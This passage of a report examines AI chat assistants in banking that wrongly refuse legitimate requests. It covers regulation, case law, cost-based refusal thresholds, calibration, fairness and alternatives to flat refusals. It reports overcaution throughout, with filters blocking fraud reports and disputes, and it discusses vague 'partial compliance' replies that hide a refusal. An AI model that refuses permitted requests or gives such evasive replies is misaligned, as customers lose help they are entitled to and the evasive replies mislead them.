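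In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the Consumer Duty. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as a wait-and-see approach and asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how consumer-protection rules apply to AI. Customers can't sue for a breach of the Consumer Duty itself, but they can complain to the ombudsman or wait for the FCA to act.

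### The right to a person in the EU

Directive 2023/2673 covers financial contracts that consumers make at a distance, for example online. Since 19 June 2026, EU customers have had the right to request and obtain human intervention before signing such a contract if the firm uses online tools such as chatbots to explain the product. After signing, the right applies only in justified cases. The employee must use the same language as the information the customer received before the contract.

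The duty to provide a human begins when the customer asks for one. An assistant can refuse to explain a savings plan without breaching this duty, as long as an employee takes over when the customer asks. A breach is more likely when the assistant fails to recognise the request. A customer might write "Is there anyone real there?" or "I'm done with this robot", and an intent classifier might label both as small talk. A guardrail could also block an angry demand for a person because it contains a swear word. A bank can test for this with little effort by collecting the ways its customers ask for a human and checking that each one leads to a transfer to an employee.

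The right is limited because it works through each member state's own law, and other EU rules on explaining a product, such as those for mortgages and consumer credit, can apply instead. The phrase "in justified cases" is also vague. A customer with a stolen card clearly has a good reason to need a person, but one asking about a branch's opening hours probably does not.

The EU's AI Act does less about refusals. Since August 2026 it has required companies to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. An assistant that discloses it is an AI can refuse every question and still comply with this duty. The disclosure is some indirect help, because a customer who knows that software wrote the refusal is more likely to ask for a person.

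In November 2025, EU negotiators agreed on a new payments regulation under which customers must have access to human support, not only chatbots. This would cover stolen cards and disputed transfers, which the directive on distance contracts covers only in justified cases.

### Singapore's guardrail handbook

The Association of Banks in Singapore's *Handbook on Generative AI Guardrails in Banking* (2025) is the most detailed industry guide to these filters. It describes nine types of guardrail, with specific controls for each, and draws on the experience of ten banks, including DBS, OCBC, HSBC and Citibank. It has a foreword by the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

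The handbook lists refusal as a possible response for three of the controls. One screens the customer's prompt and can reject it. Another checks the model's output and can reject the prompt that produced it. A third compares the output with the source documents and can refuse the request if the two don't match. The handbook also lists gentler responses, such as rewording the prompt, generating a new answer or adding a qualification, but it gives no rule for choosing between them.

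The handbook includes no measure of wrongful blocking. The ten risks it covers include invented answers, offensive output, bias and overconfidence, but not refusing legitimate requests. It recommends metrics for accuracy, bias and toxicity but sets no maximum false-positive rate for filters. Banks are to test different filter settings against "the desired standards", which each bank has to define for itself. A bank could adopt every control in the handbook and still have no metric showing that it blocked 10% of its customers' acceptable messages.

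Some of the handbook's advice could still reveal false refusals. It recommends letting users rate answers for accuracy and relevance, and having staff review samples of output. Its section on tools that write code suggests giving users a way to report that the tool has failed to respond to their prompt, and bank customers could use the same feature. The handbook's two worked examples, summarising documents and writing code, are mainly tasks for employees' tools, which also makes the omission easier to understand.

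The handbook is voluntary, but under Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in effect since December 2024, a bank that fails in one of its duties may have to bear a customer's losses from some phishing scams. Those duties include providing a channel for reporting scams at any hour and a way for customers to block their own accounts. If a filter blocked scam reports in the only channel open at night, the bank would struggle to argue that it had met the reporting duty.

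### Liability for a wrong answer

Air Canada lost a case because its chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about bereavement fares in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. It replied that travellers could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not give the discount after travel, and the chatbot's reply linked to a page with that rule. Moffatt bought the tickets, and the airline refused the claim.

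In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website's chatbot and awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

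The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning would easily apply to a bank. A customer who relied on an assistant's wrong statement that a mortgage had no early repayment charge could make much the same argument.

Moffatt won because Air Canada's chatbot made a false statement and the customer reasonably relied on it. A bare refusal gives the customer no statement to rely on. If the chatbot had replied "I don't know, but this page explains the policy", Air Canada would almost certainly have owed nothing. A bank lawyer who reads the case could sensibly conclude that the assistant should refuse whenever it is unsure.

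That conclusion applies only where no separate duty requires the company to act on the customer's message, as with a question about a fare or a fee. A report of theft, a dispute or a complaint has a legal effect even if the assistant refuses to deal with it.

A refusal can also contain a false statement. "I can't look into that" is safe under *Moffatt*, but "That charge can't be disputed" is a claim about the customer's rights. If that claim is wrong and leads the customer to miss a deadline, the bank may be sued for misrepresentation as well as under the billing rules. A model that invents a reason for its refusal is therefore a greater legal risk than one that declines and gives a phone number.

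### Enforcement so far

No published judgment or enforcement order appears to have been based on a false refusal by an AI filter. The closest cases are CFPB settlements with companies whose systems lost, rejected or obstructed customers' reports.

| Companies and date | What went wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America, July 2022 | An automated fraud filter rejected claims of unauthorised transactions on prepaid benefit cards and froze accounts, in place of proper investigations | $100 million penalty to the CFPB and $125 million to a second regulator, plus refunds |
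| Apple and Goldman Sachs, October 2024 | Apple failed to pass on tens of thousands of Apple Card disputes, and Goldman Sachs mishandled many that it did receive | $70 million in penalties and at least $19.8 million for customers |
| Block (Cash App), January 2025 | Weak fraud investigations and poor customer service. Callers to the number on the card heard a recording that sent them back to the app | $55 million penalty and up to $120 million for customers |

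The Apple case is the closest to a refusal in chat. Customers could report a problem with a charge by sending a message from their phones. After a change in 2020, Apple also asked them to complete a second form, and it did not forward many of the disputes where customers left that form unfinished. The CFPB considered many of the original messages valid billing error notices even without the form. By the same logic, a dispute that reaches a bank through a channel it offers for disputes would count as a notice even if software then failed to process it.

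Bank of America's filter resembles a guardrail in another way, since it screened fraud reports for warning signs and wrongly rejected many genuine ones. But it screened formal claims rather than chat messages, and it used a list of flags rather than a language model. All three matters were settled, so no court tested the CFPB's reading of the law. They also predate the agency's retreat from enforcement.

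There is even less precedent outside the US. The FCA does not appear to have brought a Consumer Duty case over a chatbot's refusals, and the EU's right to human intervention is less than six months old.

A test case could take a long time to arrive. In the stolen-card example, the argument over Monday's message is worth $460 to the customer, and most banks would rather refund that than argue in court about whether a message blocked by their filter counted as notice. Many US account agreements send disputes to private arbitration, which seldom produces a published decision. The customer would also have to find out that a filter had blocked her message, and nothing in the reply she received indicates that.

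## How to set the refusal threshold

When a bank sets a refusal threshold, it has to compare the harm that wrong answers can cause with the harm that false refusals can cause. Both depend on what the customer is asking.

### The cost rule

Suppose a filter estimates that a message has probability p of being a violation. Call the cost of answering a bad request A and the cost of refusing a good one R. Answering has an expected cost of p × A. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, because a refusal is a mistake only if the message was acceptable. Refusing is therefore cheaper when p × A > (1 − p) × R, which rearranges to

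p > R ÷ (R + A).

The right-hand side is the refusal threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the harms from the two errors, so doubling both harms doesn't change it. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

The rule applies *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), which tells a classifier's user to choose the action with the lowest expected cost, given the classifier's probabilities. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) had already derived the best rule for a system that may decline to classify an uncertain example. Chow uses "reject" to mean leaving the decision to someone else, which is closer to a handoff than to a refusal.

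The costs in these two examples are invented. In the first, a customer asks whether an investment account would suit them. A bad answer costs $500 in compensation and staff time, while a false refusal costs $5, because the customer can easily ask an adviser. In the second, a customer reports a stolen card. If the assistant acts on a bogus report, replacing the card costs $50. If it refuses a genuine one, the thief spends another $450.

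| Request | A | R | Refusal threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product suitability | $500 | $5 | 5 ÷ 505, or about 1% |
| Stolen card | $50 | $450 | 450 ÷ 500, or 90% |

A bank that set the refusal threshold at 1% for every request would refuse a stolen-card report with a 10% chance of being bogus, at an expected cost of $405, compared with $5 for answering. At 90%, it would answer a suitability question with a 50% chance of a violation, at an expected cost of $250, compared with $2.50 for refusing. A 50% threshold would lead to both kinds of error. The assistant would answer a suitability question with a 40% chance of a violation (an expected $200, against $3 for refusing) and refuse a stolen-card report with a 60% chance of being bogus ($180, against $30 for answering).

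The bank needs a separate threshold for each type of request, so the system has to identify the type before it decides whether to refuse. In Ryt Bank's published sequence, the input guardrail runs before the intent classifier. A bank with that design would have to swap the two steps or run them together. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) also sets thresholds by type, for AI agents that call software tools. Each type of field in a tool call gets its own threshold and error limit, except that high-risk types with too few examples to treat separately are pooled.

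### When violations are rare

Suppose customers send a million messages and 0.1% of them are violations. A filter with 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 violations. It also blocks 2% of the 999,000 acceptable messages, or 19,980. Its precision is 900 ÷ 20,880, or about 4%, so it makes roughly 22 false refusals for each violation it stops.

Published filters would do no better at that prevalence. In *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, one of the better-balanced guardrails missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. At those rates it would block about 91,000 acceptable messages in a million, with a precision of 1%. Benchmark prompts are harder than most of a bank's traffic, but there would still be many false refusals on easier prompts. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than 1.5% of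 ordinary prompts, such as school maths problems and coding tasks. At a rate of 1.5%, a bank would still wrongly refuse 14,985 messages in a million.

A filter with low precision can still save money. With the suitability costs, the 900 correct blocks save $450,000 and the 19,980 false ones cost $99,900, so the filter is worth having. With the stolen-card costs, the correct blocks save $45,000 and the false ones cost almost $9 million. In general, a filter saves money if its precision is higher than R ÷ (R + A). This filter's precision of 4% is above that threshold with the suitability costs and far below it with the stolen-card costs. A bank can make this comparison even if the filter gives only a yes or a no.

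### Scores that mean what they say

The cost rule works only if p is a real probability, so the guardrail's scores must be calibrated. For example, about 20% of the messages that score 20% should be violations. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guardrails on 12 public benchmarks. It grouped their predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The best guardrail for user messages had an average gap of 14.4 percentage points, and the best for model replies had a gap of 11.4. Several guardrails assigned 90% to 100% confidence to most of their verdicts, including many wrong ones.

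A 1% threshold is meaningless when the gap is 14 points. Liu and colleagues reduced the gap without retraining the guardrails. Temperature scaling worked best for replies. It divides the model's raw scores by a number fitted on labelled examples, which makes an overconfident model's probabilities less extreme. For user messages, contextual calibration worked better. It corrects for the model's built-in bias towards one verdict and doesn't need labelled examples.

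Some guardrails produce scores that leave no room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guardrail that reasons in writing before it gives a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. At a 1% false-positive rate, it kept only about a tenth of its recall. A simpler guardrail that returned only a label had scores within 4.3 points of its accuracy, and temperature scaling cut that gap to 1.5 points.

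A well-calibrated score overstates the chance of a violation when violations are rarer among customers' messages than in the test data. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), a study of filters that screen documents for planted falsehoods, identifies the assumption that violations are equally common in both as the one that fails in use. If a vendor calibrates a filter on equal numbers of violations and acceptable messages, a score of 90% means nine violations for every acceptable message. At a bank where one message in 1,000 is a violation, acceptable messages are 999 times as common as violations, so the same score means nine violations for every 999 acceptable messages, or about a 0.9% chance of a violation. A suitability question with that score falls just below the 1% threshold, so the assistant should answer it. This correction assumes that violations and acceptable messages each look the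 same as they did in the test data.

A bank should get a score from the model and apply the threshold in ordinary code, rather than put the threshold in the model's instructions ("refuse if you are more than 1% sure this is a violation"), because models follow such instructions badly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although the stated confidence threshold was only 10%. Greater ability doesn't fix this. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored 20 models on 15,000 questions, with a penalty for each wrong answer that depended on its consequences and a fixed penalty for each needless refusal. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. But it declined only 62% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 80% for GPT-5, and its overall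 score was slightly lower.

### The price of a handoff

A handoff adds a third option to answering and refusing. If it costs H, it is better than answering when p is above H ÷ A and better than refusing when p is below 1 − H ÷ R. With H at $4, the two requests divide as follows.

| Request | Answer | Hand off | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product suitability | Below 0.8% | 0.8% to 20% | Above 20% |
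| Stolen card | Below 8% | 8% to 99% | Above 99% |

The assistant now almost never refuses a stolen-card report. Handing off is worthwhile only if H is less than A × R ÷ (A + R), which is $4.95 for the suitability question and $45 for the stolen card. If H is higher, the original threshold applies again. The 2021 survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* makes the same point about classifiers in general, that passing on a decision has to lead to a smaller loss than making it every time.

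H includes the customer's wait as well as the employee's wages. At three in the morning, with one person on duty, a handoff might take an hour and let the thief spend $60. In that case, the assistant should freeze the card instead of handing off the request.

H also has to cover employees' mistakes. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud in instant payments. Under one policy that combined an automatic rule with human review, the simulated bank refused 404 legitimate transfers in 20 days, and analysts were responsible for 361 of them.

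### Harms without a price

A bank should prevent some harms with fixed rules rather than weigh them in the calculation. It should withhold an account balance until it has checked who is asking, even if the expected compensation for telling a stranger is less than the cost of annoying a genuine customer. It should also have a fixed rule against knowingly helping with money laundering.

Some messages, such as theft reports, disputes and complaints, can create a legal duty. The bank should record these and send them to someone who can act, whatever score the filter gives them. The cost rule then applies to all other messages, which make up most of the traffic.

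### Methods that guarantee an error rate

A bank may prefer to set a limit, such as missing no more than 5% of violations, and refuse as little as possible within it. If the bank tries several thresholds on labelled messages and picks one that meets the limit, that threshold often misses too many violations on new messages, because it may have met the limit partly by luck.

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) compares ways of setting a threshold for models that return a score instead of text. Each threshold was meant to limit the share of bad items among those the system let through. Taking the scores at face value broke the limit in 42% of settings, and picking the threshold that looked best on labelled data broke it in 52%. A method called Learn Then Test broke it in 7.8%. It tests thresholds in a fixed order and keeps one only if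 the labelled data would be very unlikely had the true error rate been over the limit. However, in 129 of 282 settings it approved no threshold, so the system had to block everything.

A limit on the share of violations among answered messages suits test sets in which about half the messages are violations. At a bank where 0.1% of messages are violations, an assistant that answered everything would already meet a 1% limit. A limit on the share of all violations that the assistant misses is more useful there.

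Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, can enforce such a limit. The bank collects n known violations and counts the number m that a given threshold would miss. It then uses the highest threshold for which

(m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ the limit.

With 199 violations and a limit of 5%, the threshold may miss up to nine. The extra 1 in each bracket accounts for the next, unseen violation by treating it as missed. With fewer than 19 violations, no threshold meets this limit, so the assistant has to refuse everything. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 violations, and if one message in 1,000 is a violation, the bank would have to search about a million messages to find them.

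The same method can limit false refusals, for which there are plenty of examples. A bank that wants to refuse no more than 1% of genuine fraud reports could label 999 such reports and use the lowest threshold that refuses nine or fewer. The bank may not be able to meet both limits, in which case it needs a better filter.

The guarantee requires that the loss has an upper bound and that lowering the threshold never causes more misses. Both are true here. It also requires future messages to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, which roughly means that they come from the same source and their order carries no information. Fraudsters who change their wording to get past the filter violate this condition, and so does a new product that brings new questions. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) reports 16 hard cases in which thresholds were moved from one dataset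 to another and the model's error rate was already above the limit. The guarantee failed in 14 of them.

The guarantee is also about averages. The expected miss rate over many possible labelled samples stays within the limit, but the miss rate at one bank's threshold could exceed it. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares this with a stricter guarantee that holds with high probability for the chosen threshold. The stricter version usually needs more data and leads to more refusals, but it may be worth using when a single violation would be very serious.

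Kotte also gives the minimum share of questions an assistant must decline to stay within a given error limit. If an assistant would get 20% of questions wrong, and the bank accepts errors in only 5% of the answers it gives, the assistant must decline at least (0.20 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or 15.8%, of questions, even if it declines only questions it would get wrong. To decline fewer within that limit, the bank has to improve its retrieval or its model.

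Many commercial guardrails return only a verdict, with no score to which a threshold could be applied. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, instead vary the instructions given to the language model that judges each message. They generate a set of prompts and test each on attacks that were not used to write it. They discard any prompt that might miss a larger share of attacks than a set limit allows, then keep the one that blocks the fewest acceptable messages. The method stayed within the limit on four datasets of attacks, such as attempts to extract confidential information, but none of the datasets came from a bank.

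### Fairness between groups

False-positive rates are equal when acceptable messages from each group of customers have the same chance of being refused. A single threshold doesn't ensure this, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. In this invented example, each group sends 100,000 messages, every message scores either 0.1% or 5%, and the threshold is 1%. Group B asks more often about cash and transfers abroad, subjects that are also common among violations.

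| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 0.1% (answered) | 98,000 | 94,000 |
| Violations among them | 98 | 94 |
| Messages scored 5% (refused) | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations among them | 100 | 300 |
| Acceptable messages refused | 1,900 | 5,700 |
| Precision | 5% | 5% |
| False-positive rate | 1.9% | 5.7% |

Refusals are equally likely to be right in both groups, but a law-abiding customer in group B is three times as likely to be refused as one in group A. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) proves that when violations are more common in one group, an imperfect classifier with equal precision across groups can't also have equal false-positive rates and equal recall. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Their three conditions are calibration within each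 group, the same average score for acceptable cases in both groups, and the same average score for violations in both groups. A scoring system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same share of violations.

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) shows how to equalise error rates by giving each group its own threshold. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, studied decisions about jailing defendants before trial. They found that the best rule uses one threshold for everyone, unless false-positive rates must be equal, in which case it generally needs separate thresholds. Critics object that people with the same estimated risk would then get different treatment because of their group, as *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) points out.

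Separate thresholds by race would also expose a bank to lawsuits. Regulation B's rule on proxies covers even criteria meant to help a group, so a bank could breach it by setting a looser threshold for messages in African American English to help Black customers. *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019) notes that the method assumes the system knows each person's group, so a bank would have to guess a customer's race from a chat message.

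Retraining the filter, or buying one with a smaller gap, is legally safer because the bank then applies the same filter and threshold to every customer. A challenger could still argue that the bank chose the filter for its racial effect, but the bank has a good defense if it chose the filter because it made fewer mistakes.

The impossibility results also don't justify every gap between groups, because they apply when groups differ in how often they break the rules. The dialect studies instead found filters that gave the same request a higher score because of its grammar. Those scores are miscalibrated, and correcting them narrows the gap without any trade-off between definitions of fairness. In a paired-prompt audit, both versions of each request are equally acceptable, so the share of violations is identical by design and the impossibility results can't explain a gap.

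Equal refusal rates across groups are a different and worse goal. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) uses medical screening to show that forcing decision rates to be equal can harm members of every group. If one group sends more genuine fraud reports, a bank could equalise refusal rates without helping anyone, by refusing more of the other group's acceptable messages.

### Testing and monitoring

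*ClinGuard* (2026) describes a routine for setting thresholds in hospital software, and much of it carries over to a bank.

1. List the types of request. For each one, record A, R and H, who bears each cost, and any fixed rule.
2. Run the filter in shadow mode, in which it scores real messages and logs what it would have done but blocks nothing. *ClinGuard* suggests a few hundred cases of each type as a working minimum.
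3. Have people who didn't write the rules label a sample, with extra messages from near the proposed threshold. When they disagree, treat it as a sign that the rule is unclear.
4. Calibrate the scores, correct them for the real share of violations and calculate the thresholds. Check recall and false-positive rates on fresh messages, by type of request and by dialect or language.
5. Record each threshold, the reason for it and the person responsible, then switch the filter on.
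6. Review a sample of refusals every week. If the false-positive rate for any type passes a set ceiling, return that threshold to shadow mode.
7. Repeat the tests after any change to the model, the filter or the instructions.

Step 6 doesn't find the violations the system missed, because those are among the messages it answered. The bank therefore has to test recall by sending the system known violations.

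Step 7 matters because a threshold can fail even if no one changes it. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied guardrails that read a language model's internal activity. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying model with another version. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The usual measure of a filter, how reliably harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones, barely changed. Changing the guardrail itself causes a similar problem. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) reports that the threshold for a 2% false-alarm rate differed more than threefold among six models.

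Resetting the threshold after a model update takes little work. Shire and Kim kept a set of harmless prompts, scored them again after each update and moved the threshold until it flagged 1% of them. A bank that stored 1,000 acceptable messages would expect about 10 flags, and 20 or more would be good reason to stop the release. The stored set needs protection from tampering, because when the researchers slipped 10 carefully chosen harmful prompts into a set of 1,000, the reset threshold caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

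### Arguments against pricing refusals

The dollar figures are guesses. *SecureBank* (2025) counts a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm, and calls the ratio an experimental assumption, not an estimate for banks. *PixSim* found no public source for the harm of a blocked transfer and tried a range of values. But any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of a false refusal and the harm of a violation. A bank that leaves its filter at 50% in effect treats the two as equal for every kind of request.

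Rough estimates of R are often good enough. If the true values are between half and double those in the example, the threshold is between 0.5% and 2% for suitability questions and between 82% and 95% for stolen cards. Even if both estimates are off by a factor of ten in the directions that bring the thresholds closer together, they are still well apart, at 9% and 47%. If the bank can't agree at all on how bad each kind of error is, it can set limits on error rates instead, as with conformal risk control.

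Rare disasters are harder to deal with. If one bad answer in 10,000 leads to a $5 million loss, the average cost of a bad answer rises by $500. The suitability threshold then falls from 1% to 0.5%, which changes little, but the stolen-card threshold falls from 90% to 45%. A bank with evidence of such a risk should include it in A. It should also look for disasters caused by refusals, such as a badly written rule that blocks every fraud report during a wave of scams.

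The bank can often leave the riskiest step of a request to an employee. Freezing a card is easy to undo, but sending a replacement to a new address is not. If the assistant freezes the card at once and an employee handles the address, a fake report can't do much damage, so A stays near $50 and the threshold stays high.

The most serious weakness is that the bank does the calculation while the customer bears much of R. Suppose a refused stolen-card report costs the customer $445 and the bank $5 in goodwill. A bank that counts only its own costs gets a threshold of 5 ÷ 55, or 9%, instead of 90%. If a refusal earns the bank a $30 late fee and costs it only $5 in goodwill, R is negative, and the rule would have the bank refuse every such request.

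The arithmetic can't correct this, because the bank chooses the value of R, but liability rules can. If a blocked chat message counts as notice under Regulation E, the bank bears most of the customer's loss. Where the law doesn't shift the loss to the bank, the bank has to choose to count it in full. It could get its estimate of R from the staff who handle complaints rather than from the team whose budget improves when fewer customers reach a human.

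## Alternatives to a flat refusal, and what firms have done

The threshold rule treats the cost of a false refusal, R, as fixed, but a bank can lower R by offering refused customers useful help. In the stolen-card example, a false refusal cost $450 because the thief kept spending. If the refusal came with a button to freeze the card and that cut the loss to $100, the threshold would drop from 90% to 100 ÷ 150, or 67%. The bank could then screen reports more strictly.

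### Five alternatives

These messages and replies are invented.

| Alternative | Customer's message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | "What does it cost to send £500 to Poland, and will the rate be better on Friday?" | "The fee is £3. I can't predict Friday's exchange rate." |
| Clarifying question | "How do I get into Dad's account?" | "Are you helping him manage it, or has he died? The steps are different." |
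| General information, with the reason for the limit | "Should I buy the Global Growth fund?" | "I can't recommend a fund, because this bank doesn't have permission to give that advice. I can explain what the fund charges and what it invests in." |
| Safe action | "My card's been stolen. Send a new one to my sister's." | "I've frozen the card. An employee has to check the new address before we send a replacement." |
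| Handoff | "You charged me twice and I can't pay my rent." | "I've recorded your complaint. Someone from the disputes team is joining this chat and can see what you wrote." |

An assistant that gives a partial answer has to say what it left out. If the first reply gave the fee but ignored the question about Friday, it would be a soft refusal of half the message. A clarifying question is worth asking only if the customer's answer could change the reply. In the study by Haq and Saldías, Gemma's requests for a fuller prompt did not meet this condition.

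The assistant should take an action itself only if the action is easy to undo and the customer has logged in. It should wait for the bank's system to confirm the action before telling the customer it is done. A customer who reads "I've frozen the card" stops worrying about the thief, so a false confirmation does more harm than a refusal. A handoff works only if an employee is free to take it, which is why the threshold rule includes the cost of a handoff.

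An input guardrail can prevent all five alternatives, because it may block the message before it reaches the model. The bank can work around this by attaching a different reply to each category in the filter. A message blocked as possible fraud could return the fraud team's number and a button to freeze the card, which would help a victim a great deal but be of little use to a fraudster.

### How users judge different refusals

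Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested how people react to different kinds of refusal. They recruited 480 people in the US through the survey site Prolific. Each participant asked four chatbots two questions each, which produced 3,840 ratings. The questions sounded neutral, but each came with a harmless or harmful purpose for the participant to imagine. For example, participants asking about high-return investments imagined being either a financial adviser preparing a seminar or a fraudster planning a Ponzi scheme.

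For half of the participants, the chatbots answered the harmless requests and refused the harmful ones. For the other half they did the reverse, so each of these participants received four false refusals. GPT-4o had written all the replies in advance, in five styles. This table gives the average ratings on a 1–7 scale, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| Style of reply | Helpfulness | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration |
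|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 |
| Vague answer that doesn't admit to refusing | 3.96 | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Refusal with a related alternative | 2.59 | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Flat refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 |

Giving a reason raised a refusal's transparency rating by about 1.5 points but raised its helpfulness rating much less. The style of the reply explained 52% of the variation in how far participants thought the chatbot had complied, and 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate they found it. Participants' imagined purpose explained less than 0.1% of the variation in either.

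The paper claims that people with a harmful purpose reacted worse to refusals than people with a harmless one. Its regression can't support this, because it includes purpose, style of reply and whether a refusal was a mistake, and in this design the first two determine the third. Adding up the coefficients gives the opposite result for flat refusals, with participants who had a harmless purpose about 0.7 points less satisfied than those who had a harmful one. Compared with a full answer, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction among participants with a harmless purpose by 3.9 points, a refusal with a reason by 3.2 and a vague answer by 1.6.

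Zheng and colleagues recommend the vague answer, which they call partial compliance and define as a reply that appears cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete. In a bank this is a soft refusal, and a bank should not copy it. Participants rated the vague answers about as transparent as refusals that gave a reason, which suggests that many didn't notice what was missing. They gave their ratings immediately and had nothing at stake, unlike a customer with a deadline for disputing a charge.

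The study's questions also suited vague answers. They included "How do vaccines work?" and "What are the impacts of inflation on everyday life?", which general information can mostly answer. General information is only a small part of the answer a bank customer needs to "Why did you charge me £35?" A bank can take from the study that some relevant content greatly softens a refusal. The study did not include an honest partial answer, which supplies that content and also tells the customer what is missing.

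Language models seldom use the vague style. Zheng and colleagues found it less common than the other kinds of refusal across nine models. Six models that score replies, including five of a kind developers use in training, often ranked it last among the refusals. The paper treats this as a mismatch with what users want, but for banking the scoring models' ranking is better than the users' preference.

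### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI changed its approach to refusals when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse. This works badly when the same question could come from an honest person or a dangerous one. OpenAI's example was a question about how much energy it takes to ignite a firework, which a display technician and a bomb-maker might both ask.

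OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that judges the reply rather than the request. Each reply is scored for safety and for helpfulness, and the model's reward is the two scores multiplied together. A reply with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward because it scores low on helpfulness. If the full answer would be unsafe, the model gets the most reward by giving the safe part, or by explaining why it can't help and suggesting something else. OpenAI reported that this method produced more helpful replies than refusal training, and that the remaining safety failures were less severe.

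OpenAI's safety reports do not show how far false refusals fell. The GPT-4.5 system card, from February 2025, included a score for complying with harmless requests. The GPT-5 card scored text replies on whether they avoided forbidden content, and a model could do well on that measure by refusing too much. Anthropic's 2026 system cards give over-refusal rates, which are close to zero.

Safe completion suits questions that border on regulated advice. A model trained this way should answer "Should I pay off my card or save?" with the general rule about interest rates, if the bank's filters and instructions allow it.

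### Separating harmful requests from lookalikes

Safety training causes false refusals when a model treats a harmless request as similar to a harmful one. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, measured this similarity by comparing how training on each of two prompts would change the model. If a model learns to refuse a harmful prompt x, its chance of refusing another prompt x′ rises roughly in proportion to their similarity, K:

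change in P(refusal of x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

In the models tested, K was high between harmful prompts and harmless lookalikes such as "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. K stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so training a model to refuse one kind of prompt also trained it to refuse the other.

Their remedy, contrastive refinement, adds a training stage before the usual safety training. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents the prompt as a list of numbers. The added stage adjusts the model so that, at a middle layer, the lists for harmful prompts are close to each other and far from the lists for harmless lookalikes. This stage used 500 harmful prompts and 250 lookalikes. The safety training that followed used 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals.

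The table compares models with and without the extra stage. False refusals are measured on *OR-Bench*, and the safety figure is the share of replies to harmful prompts that a judge model rated safe.

| Model | False refusals, usual training | False refusals, with refinement | Safe replies, usual training | Safe replies, with refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28% | 17% | 72% | 81% |
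| Qwen2.5 7B | 66% | 29% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41% | 15% | 93% | 91% |

False refusals fell sharply in all three models, while safety rose in one and fell by a point or two in the others. The simpler approach of adding the lookalikes, paired with helpful answers, to the ordinary training data reduced false refusals much less. Qwen2.5 7B still refused 47% of the *OR-Bench* prompts.

With this method, Llama's accuracy on one set of science questions fell from 45% to 39%, and a judge model preferred its general replies to the usual model's only 46% of the time. Lu and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, which misses polite deflections. Their results on *XSTest* are even better, but the lookalikes used in training came from that test.

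### Training on reasons without "I'm sorry"

Training examples of refusals usually start with a stock sentence, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and then explain why. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) suspected that the stock sentence was causing harm. Because it is the same for every request, the model can learn to produce it in response to an alarming word, without working out what the person wants.

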